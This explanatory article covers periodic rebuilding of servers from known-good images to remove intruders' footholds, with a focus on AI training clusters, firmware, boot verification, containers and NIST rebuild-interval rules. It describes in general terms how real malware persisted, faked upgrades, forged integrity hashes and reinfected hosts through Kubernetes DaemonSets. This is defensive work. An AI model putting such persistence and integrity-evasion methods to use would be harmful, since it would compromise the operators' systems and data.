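# Rebuilding servers from known-good images to remove intruders

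## What a foothold is and what a rebuild removes

In periodic rebuilding, which administrators also call reimaging, an operator wipes each server on a schedule and reinstalls its software from a known-good image. This image is a stored copy of an operating system and its programs that the operator believes is free of tampering. Rebuilding is meant to remove whatever intruders have left on the server, including things nobody has noticed.

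Getting into a data centre and staying there are separate problems for an intruder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers incidents that Google's security consultants investigated during 2025, attributes 32% of the break-ins whose starting point was clear to software flaws and another 11% to deceptive phone calls. Intruders can lose this access when the operator patches the flaw, an employee changes a password, or a server restarts and clears the intruder's program from its memory. They therefore usually leave something on the machine, called a foothold, that keeps their access open. A foothold's persistence is its ability to survive restarts, password changes or repairs.

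For a company that trains AI models, the most valuable thing an intruder can reach may be the file of model weights, the numbers that a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies it and has suitable hardware can run the model without paying for the training. The training code is worth stealing too. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes several break-ins in which intruders logged in to companies' internal code stores and downloaded whole repositories. An intruder can also do less noticeable harm by altering the data, the code or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a training run's state). This can change the resulting model, and may leave the developer unsure how much of several weeks' work to trust. A rebuild can shorten the time an intruder has for copying and tampering, but it can't undo copying that has already happened.

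### How intruders stay, and why nobody finds them

A scheduled task can serve as a foothold. Operating systems can start programs at set times, and administrators use this for backups and clean-up jobs. An intruder adds an entry that starts their own program, so the program starts again at the next scheduled time even if someone stops it. Mandiant recorded scheduled tasks in 11.2% of its 2025 cases.

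Another foothold is an added login key. Administrators of Linux servers commonly log in with a cryptographic key instead of a password, and each account has a list of the keys it accepts. An intruder who adds a key to that list can keep logging in as that user, even after the user's password is changed. Intruders can also modify a program that the system already uses. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, gives remote-login programs and web browsers as examples. The altered program still does its normal job, but it also does whatever the intruder added.

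Mandiant found added keys in only 0.5% of cases and modified programs in 0.2%. The scheduled-task figure appears unchanged under several headings of the same table, so it counts cases where the technique was used for any purpose. The table also includes only techniques that investigators found, so it probably undercounts the best-hidden ones.

Footholds are hard to find partly because they resemble ordinary administration. A busy server has many legitimate jobs and keys, so one more does not stand out. According to Mandiant, the more patient groups deliberately make detection harder by using tools already on the victim's machines, writing little malware of their own, imitating legitimate products and deleting their traces. Only 52% of the organisations in the 2025 cases first found evidence of the break-in themselves. Outsiders such as the police or a security company told another 34%, and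 the remaining 14% heard from the intruder, typically in a ransom note.

The median dwell time in those cases, from the intruder's arrival to discovery, was 14 days, but it varied widely by type of intruder. Extortionists eventually reveal themselves to demand payment, and the median for cases discovered this way was seven days. For espionage, the median was 122 days, which is longer than a training run of several weeks.

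Some intruders stay much longer. The group that Yoder and colleagues tracked went undetected for 393 days on average. It put a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances and on the systems that manage virtual machines, which often cannot run monitoring software and which security teams often leave out of their inventories. The records of the original break-in had often expired by the time anyone looked. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, according to *M-Trends 2026*, Google's summary of the Mandiant findings (Kutscher, 2026). After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a copy of the backdoor that would stay dormant until a date months ahead. In several other cases they had already removed the malware from the live machines, and investigators found it only in old backups.

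An intruder may also return after being found. The Hacker News (2026) reported a case, investigated by the security firm Volexity, in which intruders who had first broken in at least 18 months earlier came back after the initial clean-up.

A scheduled rebuild removes a foothold even if nobody has detected it. The operator wipes the machine whether or not anything seems wrong, so any added task, added key or altered program goes with everything else on the disk. This argument appears in a security control from NIST, the US standards agency. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces the control and matches it to the techniques it counters. The control is based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed over a long enough period. Periodic refreshing helps because nobody has to establish first whether a compromise has happened, which is often difficult. O'Reilly's *An introduction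 to immutable infrastructure* similarly argues that replacing servers automatically reduces many threats whether or not anyone detects them.

An operator who wipes a machine without examining it learns nothing about how the intruder got in and may destroy the evidence that would have shown it.

### The layers of an AI server

How much a rebuild removes depends on where the foothold is. A server for AI work has several layers of software, and only some of them are on the disk.

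Containers are the top layer. A container is a program packaged with the libraries it needs. It starts from its own image and shares the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system). The next layer down is the operating system on the disk, with its system programs, user accounts, login keys and scheduled tasks. Below that is firmware, the software stored on chips in the machine's components. The boot firmware is the first code the main processor runs, and it loads the operating system.

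The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the motherboard. NVIDIA's *First Boot Setup* describes how an administrator can use it to switch the server on remotely, so it must be running while the server is off. The network cards and accelerators (the processors that do the heavy arithmetic of training) also have firmware.

| Layer | What it holds | Does a disk rebuild overwrite it? |
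|---|---|---|
| Container | A packaged program and its libraries | Yes, if its files are on the operating-system drives |
| Operating system | Kernel, system programs, accounts, login keys, scheduled tasks | Yes |
| Data drives | Cached datasets, working files | Only if the operator reformats them too |
| Boot firmware | The first code the processor runs | No |
| BMC | Its own software and settings | No |
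| Network cards | Firmware on each card | Usually not, though some installers update it |
| Accelerators and the switches between them | Firmware on each chip or board | No |

NVIDIA's *Reimaging the System* gives an example for the company's DGX AI servers. Reinstalling takes 15 to 60 minutes and erases everything on the operating-system drives, including users' home directories. The standard option also reformats the data drives, which NVIDIA intends as a cache. NVIDIA recommends another option, which leaves the data drives' contents alone, to users who have files to keep, but a malicious script among those files would also survive. Some hardware settings stay the same too, such as how an accelerator is divided among users. The installer updates the firmware on ConnectX network cards, which takes up to five minutes a card, but updates no other system firmware.

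Reinstalling the disk leaves a lot of firmware unchanged. For one current model, the DGX B300, NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 firmware entries, each with its own version number. They include the BMC, the boot firmware, the drives, the power supplies, the accelerators and the components that check other firmware. Updating the motherboard side from the previous release takes about 1 hour 49 minutes one component at a time, or 35 minutes in parallel, and the accelerator side takes another 11 minutes. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, administrators do this through the BMC or with a tool on the host. Either way, operators have to schedule the firmware update in addition to the disk rebuild.

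NVIDIA also lets administrators run the whole reinstallation through the BMC, so the computer carrying out the wipe may be one that the wipe does not reach. Intruders seldom compromise firmware, but an implant there could survive any number of disk rebuilds.

### What lies outside the server

An AI server relies on other systems. In an NVIDIA reference design for clusters of an earlier model, the DGX B200, each server connects to a fast network for exchanging data with other servers during computation, to storage and management networks, and to a separate network for the BMC. Rebuilding one server does not change any of the systems it connects to over these networks.

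Shared storage is the most obvious place for a foothold to survive a rebuild. Servers are easy to replace only when their lasting data is stored elsewhere. Badman and Robertson, in *What is immutable infrastructure?*, describe the usual arrangement, in which each new server reconnects to outside databases or storage when it comes online. The new server therefore regains access to the same datasets and checkpoints, along with anything an intruder has hidden among them.

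Credentials matter at least as much. Mandiant found intruders using valid accounts in 17% of its 2025 cases, and remote-access services like those employees use to connect from home in 23.8%. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need a foothold on the server's disk. MITRE makes a similar point about accounts that intruders create, and also lists extra permissions granted inside the system that manages a cluster's containers. Those permissions belong to the cluster, so wiping one of its machines does not revoke them.

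The build pipeline turns source code and software packages into images, and the provisioning system orders the rebuilds and delivers the images to the machines. An intruder who controls either could make every rebuild install a tampered image.

### Periodic, immutable and ephemeral

Restoring servers on a schedule came from research on fault tolerance, the study of how systems keep working when parts of them fail. In the 1990s, researchers in that field proposed restarting long-running programs at intervals, before errors built up enough to crash them. Later researchers applied a similar treatment to servers that an attacker might have taken over.

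The term "immutable infrastructure" also came from concern about reliability. O'Reilly credits it to the software developer Chad Fowler. In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, Fowler (2013) described his fear of long-running servers. Someone makes a quick edit during an outage and never records it, scheduled jobs appear that only one person understands, and eventually nobody dares to change anything. His remedy was to build a new server for every upgrade and throw the old one away. The post does not mention intruders, but the unexplained scheduled job that worried him looks much like a foothold, and replacing the server removes both.

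Ten days earlier, *Immutable Server* (2013), which credits that phrase to Ben Butler-Cole of the consultancy Thoughtworks, had distinguished two ideas that people, even specialists, still confuse. The operator of a "phoenix" server frequently destroys it and rebuilds it from a base image. An immutable server is one that nobody modifies after it starts; to make a change, the operator changes the image and replaces the server. In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created several widely used tools for building servers, said that people sometimes call immutable infrastructure "phoenix servers".

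The difference matters a lot for security, because a rule against changing a server doesn't limit its age. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, treats the two as separate protections. On the servers, or nodes, that one of its products manages, it uses images that it treats as immutable, with the main file system read-only, and it also replaces every node after at most 21 days. Elsewhere the age limit is optional. Microsoft lets customers of a comparable service choose a maximum age for their nodes, and a sample configuration in its *Node auto provisioning disruption policies* sets it to "Never". Convox's *karpenter_node_expiry* describes a hosting platform that replaces nodes after 30 days by default but also accepts "Never".

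With the limit off, these systems can still replace a node if it has too little work or if someone changes its specification. A node that stays busy and keeps the same specification can run for a year. It would be immutable by policy throughout, but a foothold planted in its first week could still be there at the end of the year.

Such a machine may still change while it runs. Mark Burgess, who founded the company behind CFEngine, a tool for repairing the configuration of running machines, told InfoQ that "immutable" is a misnomer. He said that programs start and crash, network settings arrive after start-up, and a machine's state depends on everything that happens to it while it runs. Burgess had a commercial interest in this argument, but intruders can also change a running machine. In one case that Yoder and colleagues describe, intruders added a password-stealing component to a management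 server entirely in memory, without editing its configuration file or restarting it. A read-only disk would not have prevented that, but replacing the server would have removed the component.

An operator starts an ephemeral container from an image, lets it do its work and discards it, perhaps within minutes. A foothold confined to the container disappears with it, but the host keeps running. MITRE's list of persistence techniques includes changing the host services that create and manage containers, and those changes remain after the containers are discarded. A host can start thousands of short-lived containers a day without its own operating system ever having been reinstalled.

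## How hosts and containers are returned to a known-good image

Rebuilding a physical host takes longer than replacing a container and depends on more equipment, so more can go wrong. An operator normally moves workloads off the host, saves any evidence and restarts the machine from a source that the old system does not control. The operator then wipes the disks, writes the image, checks signatures as the new system starts, issues new credentials, tests the machine and returns it to service.

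CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sets out a similar order for federal agencies in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021). After a serious break-in, agencies are to isolate the affected machines and copy evidence before reimaging anything. They then reset passwords, reconnect and test the machines, and watch for the intruder's return. A scheduled rebuild follows much the same steps without a known intruder, and software usually controls it.

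### Draining the host and saving evidence

To drain a host, the operator closes it to new work and then lets its jobs finish or moves them. Many companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns containers to machines. When Kubernetes drains a host, it starts replacement containers elsewhere from their images, so files that an intruder added inside the old containers aren't carried over. Moving a running virtual machine is riskier because any foothold in its memory or disk moves with it. A failed drain is easy to see because the host stays partly occupied until someone steps in. This happens when a job won't stop or when a rule about the minimum number of copies of a service blocks the move.

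An operator who already suspects an intruder should cut the host off from the network and copy its memory while its programs are still running. Draining the host first would stop the programs an investigator wants to examine.

Incident responders have good reasons to oppose quick wiping. TechTarget reported a CISA warning that organisations which fix affected systems before saving data can lose the contents of memory and other traces on the host, and may alert the intruder, who can change methods and stay in the network. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) adds that a team which looks for signs of compromise only on known targets may let the intruder continue elsewhere indefinitely. A scheduled rebuild reveals less to the intruder than an emergency one, because it would have happened anyway, but it can destroy just as much evidence.

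Responders should copy a server's memory and disk before rebuilding it. Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, recommends copying the memory first and the disk straight afterwards, so that analysts can fit the two into one timeline. Until both copies are made, nobody should install patches or run antivirus software. According to a CISA fact sheet, some of the most important evidence disappears when a system shuts down, so the memory has to be copied before the restart.

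Copying an AI server's memory can take a while. Two terabytes of main memory would take about 27 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, and ordinary copying tools do not capture the accelerators' own memory. The copying program also runs on the suspect operating system, which may give it false contents. An operator can avoid that problem for the disk by restarting from a clean source and copying the disk from there, but then more time passes between the memory copy and the disk copy.

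Few operators would want to keep a full copy of every machine at every scheduled rebuild, but comparing each retired machine with its image takes far fewer resources. Before the wipe, software started from outside the old system can hash every file on the system disk and compare the hashes with the image's. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data does. Reading 500 gigabytes at two gigabytes per second takes about four minutes. If the operator can't explain a difference, they keep the disk and investigate.

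Comparing a server's files with the known-good image allows a rebuild to detect tampering as well as remove it. This method suits immutable servers, where nobody should have changed any system files. On an ordinary server, months of legitimate updates and quick fixes may hide an intruder's change. The comparison also misses footholds that exist only in memory or were already in the image.

Badman and Robertson suggest archiving an image of each server that an operator destroys, so that investigators can examine it if a break-in is discovered later. CISA recommends keeping logs for at least a year, according to TechTarget, but the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed longer than a year on average.

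### Restarting from outside and wiping the disks

The old operating system must not run the process that replaces it. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which it did. From mid-December 2024, a suspected Chinese espionage group broke into remote-access appliances made by Ivanti. The running system on these appliances installs its own upgrades, and the intruders had two ways to keep their access through an upgrade.

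One piece of malware blocked the appliance's upgrade and showed the administrator a fake progress display with thirteen steps, each taking a plausible time. It also changed the recorded version number, so the appliance reported the new version while still running the old one. Another piece of malware let the upgrade go ahead but copied itself and its companion tools into the new system. Both altered the appliance's list of expected file hashes so its built-in integrity checker would accept the changes.

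This was an upgrade rather than a full wipe, but a compromised server that runs its own reinstallation could deceive its operator in the same way. The deception did not always work, and Ivanti and its customers found break-ins through the integrity checker and other monitoring tools. The intruders had also stopped the appliances from sending their logs elsewhere, so a machine that suddenly stops sending logs deserves attention.

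OpenStack, open-source software for running a private cloud, wipes a physical server without relying on the operating system installed on it. According to OpenStack's *Node cleaning*, its service for physical servers starts the machine from a ramdisk, a small temporary operating system that runs in memory, and then sends the ramdisk instructions for wiping. If the server starts from its own disk by mistake, the ramdisk never contacts the service and the rebuild stalls. Operators can load the ramdisk over the same network that customers' machines use, which saves some setup but exposes the restarting server to whatever else is on that network.

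OpenStack wipes the disks in two passes by default. The quick pass takes seconds to minutes and destroys the records of where data is on each disk, so the server cannot restart into its old system. The thorough pass erases the data itself, which is fast on drives with a built-in secure-erase function but can take hours or days on others. The quick pass is usually enough to remove an intruder's foothold if it covers every disk, because the new system would not normally run leftover data that it can't locate. The thorough pass matters more for secrecy, because without it someone who later controls the machine might recover model weights from the old data.

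It is easy to miss a disk when wiping a server. Collins's *data from previous tenants accessible with nova baremetal* reported that OpenStack's software reset the partition table, the list of a disk's sections, on the first disk only, so the next user could read old data on the others. OpenStack has since fixed this. If a new system automatically opened an overlooked second disk and ran a start-up script from it, an intruder could regain a foothold. The installer's log might show no error, since every step it attempted had worked. An operator can catch a missed disk by checking the list of wiped disks against the machine's inventory, or by leaving a harmless marker file on each disk before the wipe and looking for it afterwards.

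When OpenStack cannot erase a disk, it normally marks the machine "clean failed" and keeps it out of use. But since the 2025.2 release, operators can write their own list of cleaning steps, and OpenStack does not check that the list includes a disk wipe. If an operator allows separate lists for individual machines, a machine's owner can supply one that does nothing. By default, OpenStack leaves firmware and boot-firmware settings unchanged.

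### Writing an image that deserves trust

The provisioning system should check the image's hash or signature before writing it, and should read the disk back afterwards. A damaged download or a failing drive then shows up as a mismatch. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes an optional addition to the periodic refreshing control discussed earlier, which requires the software and data to come from trusted sources. NIST's examples are write-once media and secure offline storage. An intruder on the network would find either hard to alter.

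None of this helps if the image contained a foothold from the start. Badman and Robertson describe a common way of making an image, in which the operator configures a running server and then captures it. If an intruder is already on that server, the capture includes whatever they left there, and each rebuild reinstalls it. The operator's signature on the image is still valid, because it shows only that nobody has changed the image since the operator signed it.

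If an image already contains an intruder's changes, comparing retired machines with it won't reveal those changes, because the machines and the image match. An unexplained program or outgoing connection that appears on every freshly rebuilt machine is a better clue. Operators can reduce the risk by building images from original packages on a clean machine used for nothing else, although an intruder may attack that machine too. In its 2025 guidance, NIST recommends checking backups and other restoration files for signs of compromise before using them.

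An image can also be clean but out of date. If it still has the software flaw that the intruder exploited, the rebuilt system will be vulnerable to the same attack, so CISA lists patching alongside reimaging.

### Checking what starts

Secure boot prevents a server from running software with a missing or invalid signature as it starts. The boot firmware holds a list of trusted public keys and uses them to check the digital signature on the boot loader, the small program that loads the operating system. The boot loader checks the kernel in the same way, and the kernel can then check drivers. If a check fails after a rebuild, the server typically does not start, often because of an unsigned driver rather than an intruder.

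A valid signature doesn't make code safe. An old boot loader with a known flaw still passes the signature check until someone adds it to the firmware's list of banned software. Servers with the manufacturer's default keys also usually accept boot loaders from several vendors, not just the operator's own image. An intruder who can change the firmware's settings may add a key or switch secure boot off, and wiping the disk doesn't undo either change. OpenStack can reset the keys to the manufacturer's defaults on some servers, but operators have to turn that step on.

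Measured boot records what the server loads and blocks nothing. Before each piece of software runs, the one before it computes its hash and sends this to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines the new hash, $m$, with the value already in one of its registers:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. Software cannot directly set the register to a value of its choice, so malware that loads late in the process can't erase the record of its own loading. Changing any component, or the order in which components load, changes the final value.

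Someone still has to check the value. The chip can sign it and send it to another machine for comparison, which is a form of attestation. Legitimate updates also change the value, so the operator must work out the expected value for each new image. Otherwise every update sets off a false alarm, and staff learn to ignore the alarms.

These checks cover the start of the process, but a system disk holds many thousands of other files. Linux can protect them with dm-verity, which makes the disk read-only and checks each block of data against a tree of hashes. The Linux kernel documentation gives the example of a disk with 32,768 blocks of 4,096 bytes, or about 134 megabytes. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 fit in one block and the hashes of all the data fill 256 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill two more, and a single block at the top holds the hashes of those two. Hashing the top block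 gives the root hash.

When a program reads a block of data, the kernel hashes the block and follows the tree up to check that the result matches the root. In the example, the tree adds 259 blocks, less than 1% of the disk. Changing any of the data would change the root, so the operator needs to protect only that 32-byte value.

The root hash needs protecting because an intruder with full access to the disk could change a file and then recalculate the whole tree. The kernel can guard against this by checking a signature on the root hash when it sets up the disk. The key must come from somewhere the intruder can't reach. In the Ivanti break-ins, one piece of malware made a new key and signed the altered list of hashes with it.

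The Linux kernel documentation also describes a setting that checks each data block only the first time the system reads it. This saves processing time, but it detects only changes made while the system is off.

Bottlerocket, Amazon's operating system for running containers, uses dm-verity to check its main system disk. According to Bottlerocket's *SECURITY FEATURES*, the kernel restarts the machine if a block fails its check, so tampering (or a faulty drive) may show up as a server that keeps restarting. Newer variants also turn on secure boot by default, but updating an older variant does not add it. An ordinary read-only setting is much weaker than dm-verity. The Ivanti intruders made the appliances' main disk writable, installed their malware and then made the disk read-only again.

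Even these systems need some writable storage. Bottlerocket's *Restricted Filesystem* lists logs, container images and configuration files among the data that must stay writable. Bottlerocket keeps `/etc`, the directory where Linux programs look for their settings, in memory, so a restart erases any direct changes to it. Google's Container-Optimized OS also resets `/etc` at each restart, according to Google Cloud's *Security Overview*, but it keeps users' home directories, logs and container images. Linux usually stores each user's list of accepted login keys in their home directory, so a key an intruder added there could survive a restart. An intruder with control of the host might also alter a stored container image, and containers later started from it would contain the change.

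Rebuilding an immutable operating system therefore means erasing its writable storage too, which a restart does not do. Other products called immutable keep even more after a restart. Fedora's version keeps `/etc` by default, and a default installation does not enforce signature checks on the system files.

Under a stricter NIST control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-34*, organisations load the operating system from media that the hardware makes read-only. Software could not change that copy, but patching it would probably mean replacing the media, which would be slow across thousands of servers.

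### New credentials, tests and return to service

The new system needs fresh passwords, keys and certificates, because an intruder may have copied the old ones before the wipe. The new ones should not be part of the image, or every machine built from it would share them. In one common arrangement, the provisioning system gives the server a short-lived, single-use token, which the server exchanges for its own credentials.

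Administrators sometimes restore a server's old identity key from a backup because other machines issue warnings when the key changes. An intruder who copied the old key can then keep using it. The same is true if administrators issue a new key without revoking the old one. They can check for this by trying the old credentials after the rebuild and confirming that other systems reject them.

Replacing credentials at different times can also leave intruders with access. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes what happened after a break-in at Aqua Security, which makes the widely used vulnerability scanner Trivy. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and later acknowledged that the attackers might have seen the new ones. Eighteen days after Aqua disclosed the break-in, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to plant malicious code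 in Trivy's releases.

Before the server returns to service, the operator checks that it is running the intended image and that its monitoring software is reporting. An AI server also needs a short trial computation to confirm that its accelerators and network cards work with the new drivers. The checks should be run from another machine where possible, since the Ivanti appliances reported a version they were not running. NIST also recommends fixing the root cause of a break-in before restored machines go back into use.

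It is safer to return a few servers to service first and watch them, in case the image has a fault that ordinary tests miss. If the intruder's activity reappears, CISA tells agencies to contain it and go back to investigating. Wiping the servers again may achieve little if the foothold is in the image, the firmware or another machine.

### What a container restart clears

A container's image is read-only. When the container starts, the host adds an empty writable layer on top. Any file changes made by the program or an intruder go into that layer and are deleted with the container.

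Restarting a container has different effects in Docker and Kubernetes. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, keeps the writable layer when an administrator restarts a container, so an added file remains. Kubernetes instead creates a new container from the image. It runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together on a host, and a pod can have temporary storage that lasts until Kubernetes removes the whole pod.

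| Where the foothold is | Kubernetes restarts the container | Kubernetes replaces the pod | Operator rebuilds the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a program in the container | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Container's writable layer | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Pod's temporary storage on the host's disk | Kept | Cleared | Cleared |
| Volume on shared storage | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Host's system disk | Kept | Kept | Cleared |
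| Cluster's stored instructions and permissions | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A volume is storage that exists separately from the container that uses it. AI containers often use volumes for datasets and checkpoints, and sometimes for code and software packages. If a new container loads a program from a volume that an intruder has altered, the intruder immediately regains a foothold. Keeping programs in the image and making volumes read-only where the work allows it removes much of this risk.

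### Why an intruder on the host or cluster outlasts containers

The separation between a container and its host can fail. AWS warns that a skilled attacker could use a configuration mistake in a container or cluster to reach the host. Bottlerocket's read-only system disk blocks some attacks of this kind, including those that use a 2019 flaw that let a malicious container overwrite the program that starts containers. An intruder who gains control of the host can interfere with every container on it.

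TeamPCP did this through an AI tool in March 2026. The group used access from the Trivy compromise to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs send requests to many companies' language models and is downloaded about 3.4 million times a day. According to Trend Micro, the malware stole credentials and, if it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, looked up every machine there. On each machine it started a new container with full privileges and access to the host's disk, which installed a backdoor on the host. The backdoor checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes and survived restarts. Deleting the original LiteLLM container would have left the backdoor running on every host it had reached.

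The malware could spread this way only where the first container had permission to create such powerful containers, a permission few applications need. Trend Micro doesn't think the group was specifically after AI systems. A researcher noticed the malware because a mistake in it made computers run out of memory, and the public Python library withdrew both versions about three hours after their release. Trend Micro estimates that without the mistake, the credential theft could have gone on for days or weeks.

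In the same campaign, the group also used the cluster's control software more directly. Eriksen's *CanisterWorm Gets Teeth* describes malware that created a DaemonSet, a standing instruction to run a copy of a container on every machine in a cluster, here including those that run the control software. The container wiped the host's disk on systems with Iranian time or language settings and installed a backdoor on all others.

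An intruder's DaemonSet can reinfect a host even after a complete rebuild, because Kubernetes stores the DaemonSet centrally and applies it to any suitable machine that joins the cluster. The rebuilt host would receive the intruder's container within moments of returning to service, and the container would reinstall the backdoor. An immutable operating system that resets its settings at each restart would remove the backdoor's start-up entry, but the container could write it again. Draining the host doesn't help either, because a drain leaves DaemonSet containers in place.

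Before rebuilding the hosts, including those that run the control software, the operator has to delete the instruction and cancel the permissions and credentials that the intruder used to create it. Restoring the cluster's database from a backup made after the break-in could bring the instruction back, so the operator has to check the backup too. Eriksen recommends finding instructions of this kind by looking for DaemonSets that have both full privileges and access to the host's whole disk. Only a few low-level infrastructure programs in a cluster should have both.

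## How often to rebuild

US government standards call for periodic rebuilding, but NIST lets each organisation set its own refresh interval, the time between rebuilds. The best interval depends mostly on how long an intruder needs to do serious harm.

### What US standards require

NIST's control for periodic refreshing is SI-14, "non-persistence". Under its wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-14 Non-Persistence*, an organisation chooses which components and services to make non-persistent, starts them in a known state, and ends them either after each session or at a frequency it sets. According to UpGuard's *SI-14*, the control is not part of any of the baselines, which are the sets of controls that NIST recommends for systems of low, moderate or high importance. An agency could therefore follow the strictest baseline in full and never rebuild a server on a schedule.

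*Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) sets out NIST's stricter rules for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information connected with a critical programme or a high-value asset. Under requirement 3.14.4e, an organisation refreshes chosen systems from a known, trusted state at a chosen frequency. The guidance is to do this often enough to stop an attack from spreading or having its intended effect, but not so often that the system becomes unstable. The paper also defines reimaging more broadly than most operators do, to include reinstalling firmware, so an ordinary disk rebuild would not meet the definition.

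The requirement binds a company only if a federal agency writes it into a contract, grant or other agreement. It would usually not cover an AI developer's own model weights.

NIST's 2019 draft included a requirement to refresh systems "at least twice annually", according to Tripwire, a security company. ND-ISAC (2019), an association of about 100 US defence companies, asked NIST to delete it, arguing that a twice-yearly refresh, along with several other proposals, would "minimally impact" the advanced attackers it was supposed to deter. The association's members would have had to pay for the work, but the arithmetic below mostly supports their argument. By 2021 NIST had replaced the number with a blank.

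NIST published Revision 3 of the requirements in May 2026. The final public draft of that revision, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), moved periodic refreshing to requirement 03.14.15E. That requirement follows SI-14 closely, and the organisation again sets the frequency. The draft keeps the advice about spread and instability but drops the passage about reinstalling firmware. A companion requirement, 03.14.04E, is based on the trusted-sources addition described earlier. The published wording may differ from the draft's.

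Under NIST's draft assessment procedures, *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for CUI* (2025), an assessor checks that the organisation has named its non-persistent components and said when it will end them, and that the components start from a known state and end when the organisation said they would. The assessor can read policies, settings and audit records, interview administrators, and test the automation. None of the listed steps involves judging whether the interval is short enough, so a company that chose to rebuild once a year, and did so, could pass.

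The US defence department's certification scheme for contractors, CMMC, does not require even that. Its highest level, Level 3, takes 24 requirements from the 2021 edition. The list in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, includes hunting for hidden intruders and verifying important software with signatures or hardware-based checks, but not 3.14.4e. The scheme has not yet adopted Revision 3, although *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert, advises companies to plan for it.

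### How long a foothold lasts

Suppose an operator rebuilds a server every $T$ days and an intruder is equally likely to break in at any time between rebuilds. The foothold then lasts $T/2$ days on average and at most $T$ days, because the next rebuild removes it. With monthly rebuilds, that means 15 days on average and 30 at most.

The average matters less than whether the intruder has time to finish. If the work takes $w$ days, the intruder succeeds only by arriving at least $w$ days before the next rebuild. The part of the interval that allows this is $T-w$ days long, so

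$$P(\text{finish}) = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{w}{T}\right).$$

An intruder who needs 10 days to complete a task has a 67% chance of finishing if servers are rebuilt every 30 days, and no chance if they are rebuilt every 7 days. Under AWS's 21-day limit, the chance would be 52%.

The formula also supports ND-ISAC's argument. With two rebuilds a year, an intruder who needs 10 days would finish about 95% of the time, while one who would otherwise have stayed for 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, would have a two-in-three chance of losing the foothold sooner. But intruders who stay for months may have taken what they wanted in the first week, so dwell time is a poor guide to $w$.

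Shortening a long interval achieves little until $T$ gets close to $w$. For the 10-day task, going from 60 days to 30 lowers the chance of success only from 83% to 67%. Going from 30 to 15 lowers it to 33%, and at 10 days it reaches zero. An operator who wants to keep the chance below some value $p$ can turn the formula round:

$$T \le \frac{w}{1-p}.$$

Keeping the chance below 10% would take a rebuild about every 11 days.

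These figures are a best case. They assume that the rebuild removes the foothold, and that the intruder is on one machine and does not come back. An intruder who spreads to other hosts or breaks in again can continue the same work.

They also assume that the intruder arrives at random. If the schedule is fixed, an intruder who can choose the moment will arrive just after a rebuild and have the full $T$ days, which is always enough to finish if $w$ is less than $T$. This raises the 67% in the monthly example to 100% but leaves the weekly example at zero.

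### Fixed and random schedules

The dates on a server's system files usually make it easy to work out when it was last rebuilt. An operator can make the next rebuild unpredictable by choosing the time at random. Ross and colleagues recommend similar measures in a separate requirement on unpredictability, 3.13.2e, which CMMC Level 3 also omits. They suggest performing routine actions at different times of day and shortening the life of credentials by random amounts.

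The most unpredictable schedule has the same chance of a rebuild in every hour, however long ago the last one was. Mathematicians say that the intervals of such a schedule have an exponential distribution. Knowing the date of the last rebuild doesn't help the intruder at all. If the mean interval is $T$, the chance of having enough time is

$$P(\text{finish}) = e^{-w/T}.$$

The drawback is that a foothold now lasts $T$ on average, twice as long as on a fixed schedule with the same number of rebuilds. This is surprising at first. It happens because a random arrival is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. Suppose an operator alternated between intervals of 1 day and 13 days. The mean interval would be 7 days, but 13 out of 14 intruders would arrive during a long one, and the average foothold would last 6.1 days instead of 3.5. In general, if the intervals have mean $T$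 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is

$$\frac{T}{2}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{T^2}\right).$$

With a fixed schedule $\sigma$ is zero. With an exponential one $\sigma$ equals $T$, which doubles the average.

An operator can also choose a schedule in between, such as picking each interval at random between $0.5T$ and $1.5T$. The table compares the schedules for an intruder who needs 10 days.

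| Schedule | Average life of a foothold | Longest possible | Chance of finishing, random arrival | Chance of finishing, arrival just after a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 67% | 100% |
| Random between 15 and 45 days | 16.3 days | 45 days | 67% | 100% |
| Exponential, mean 30 days | 30 days | No limit | 72% | 72% |
| Every 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 0% | 0% |
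| Random between 3.5 and 10.5 days | 3.8 days | 10.5 days | 0.3% | 7% |
| Exponential, mean 7 days | 7 days | No limit | 24% | 24% |

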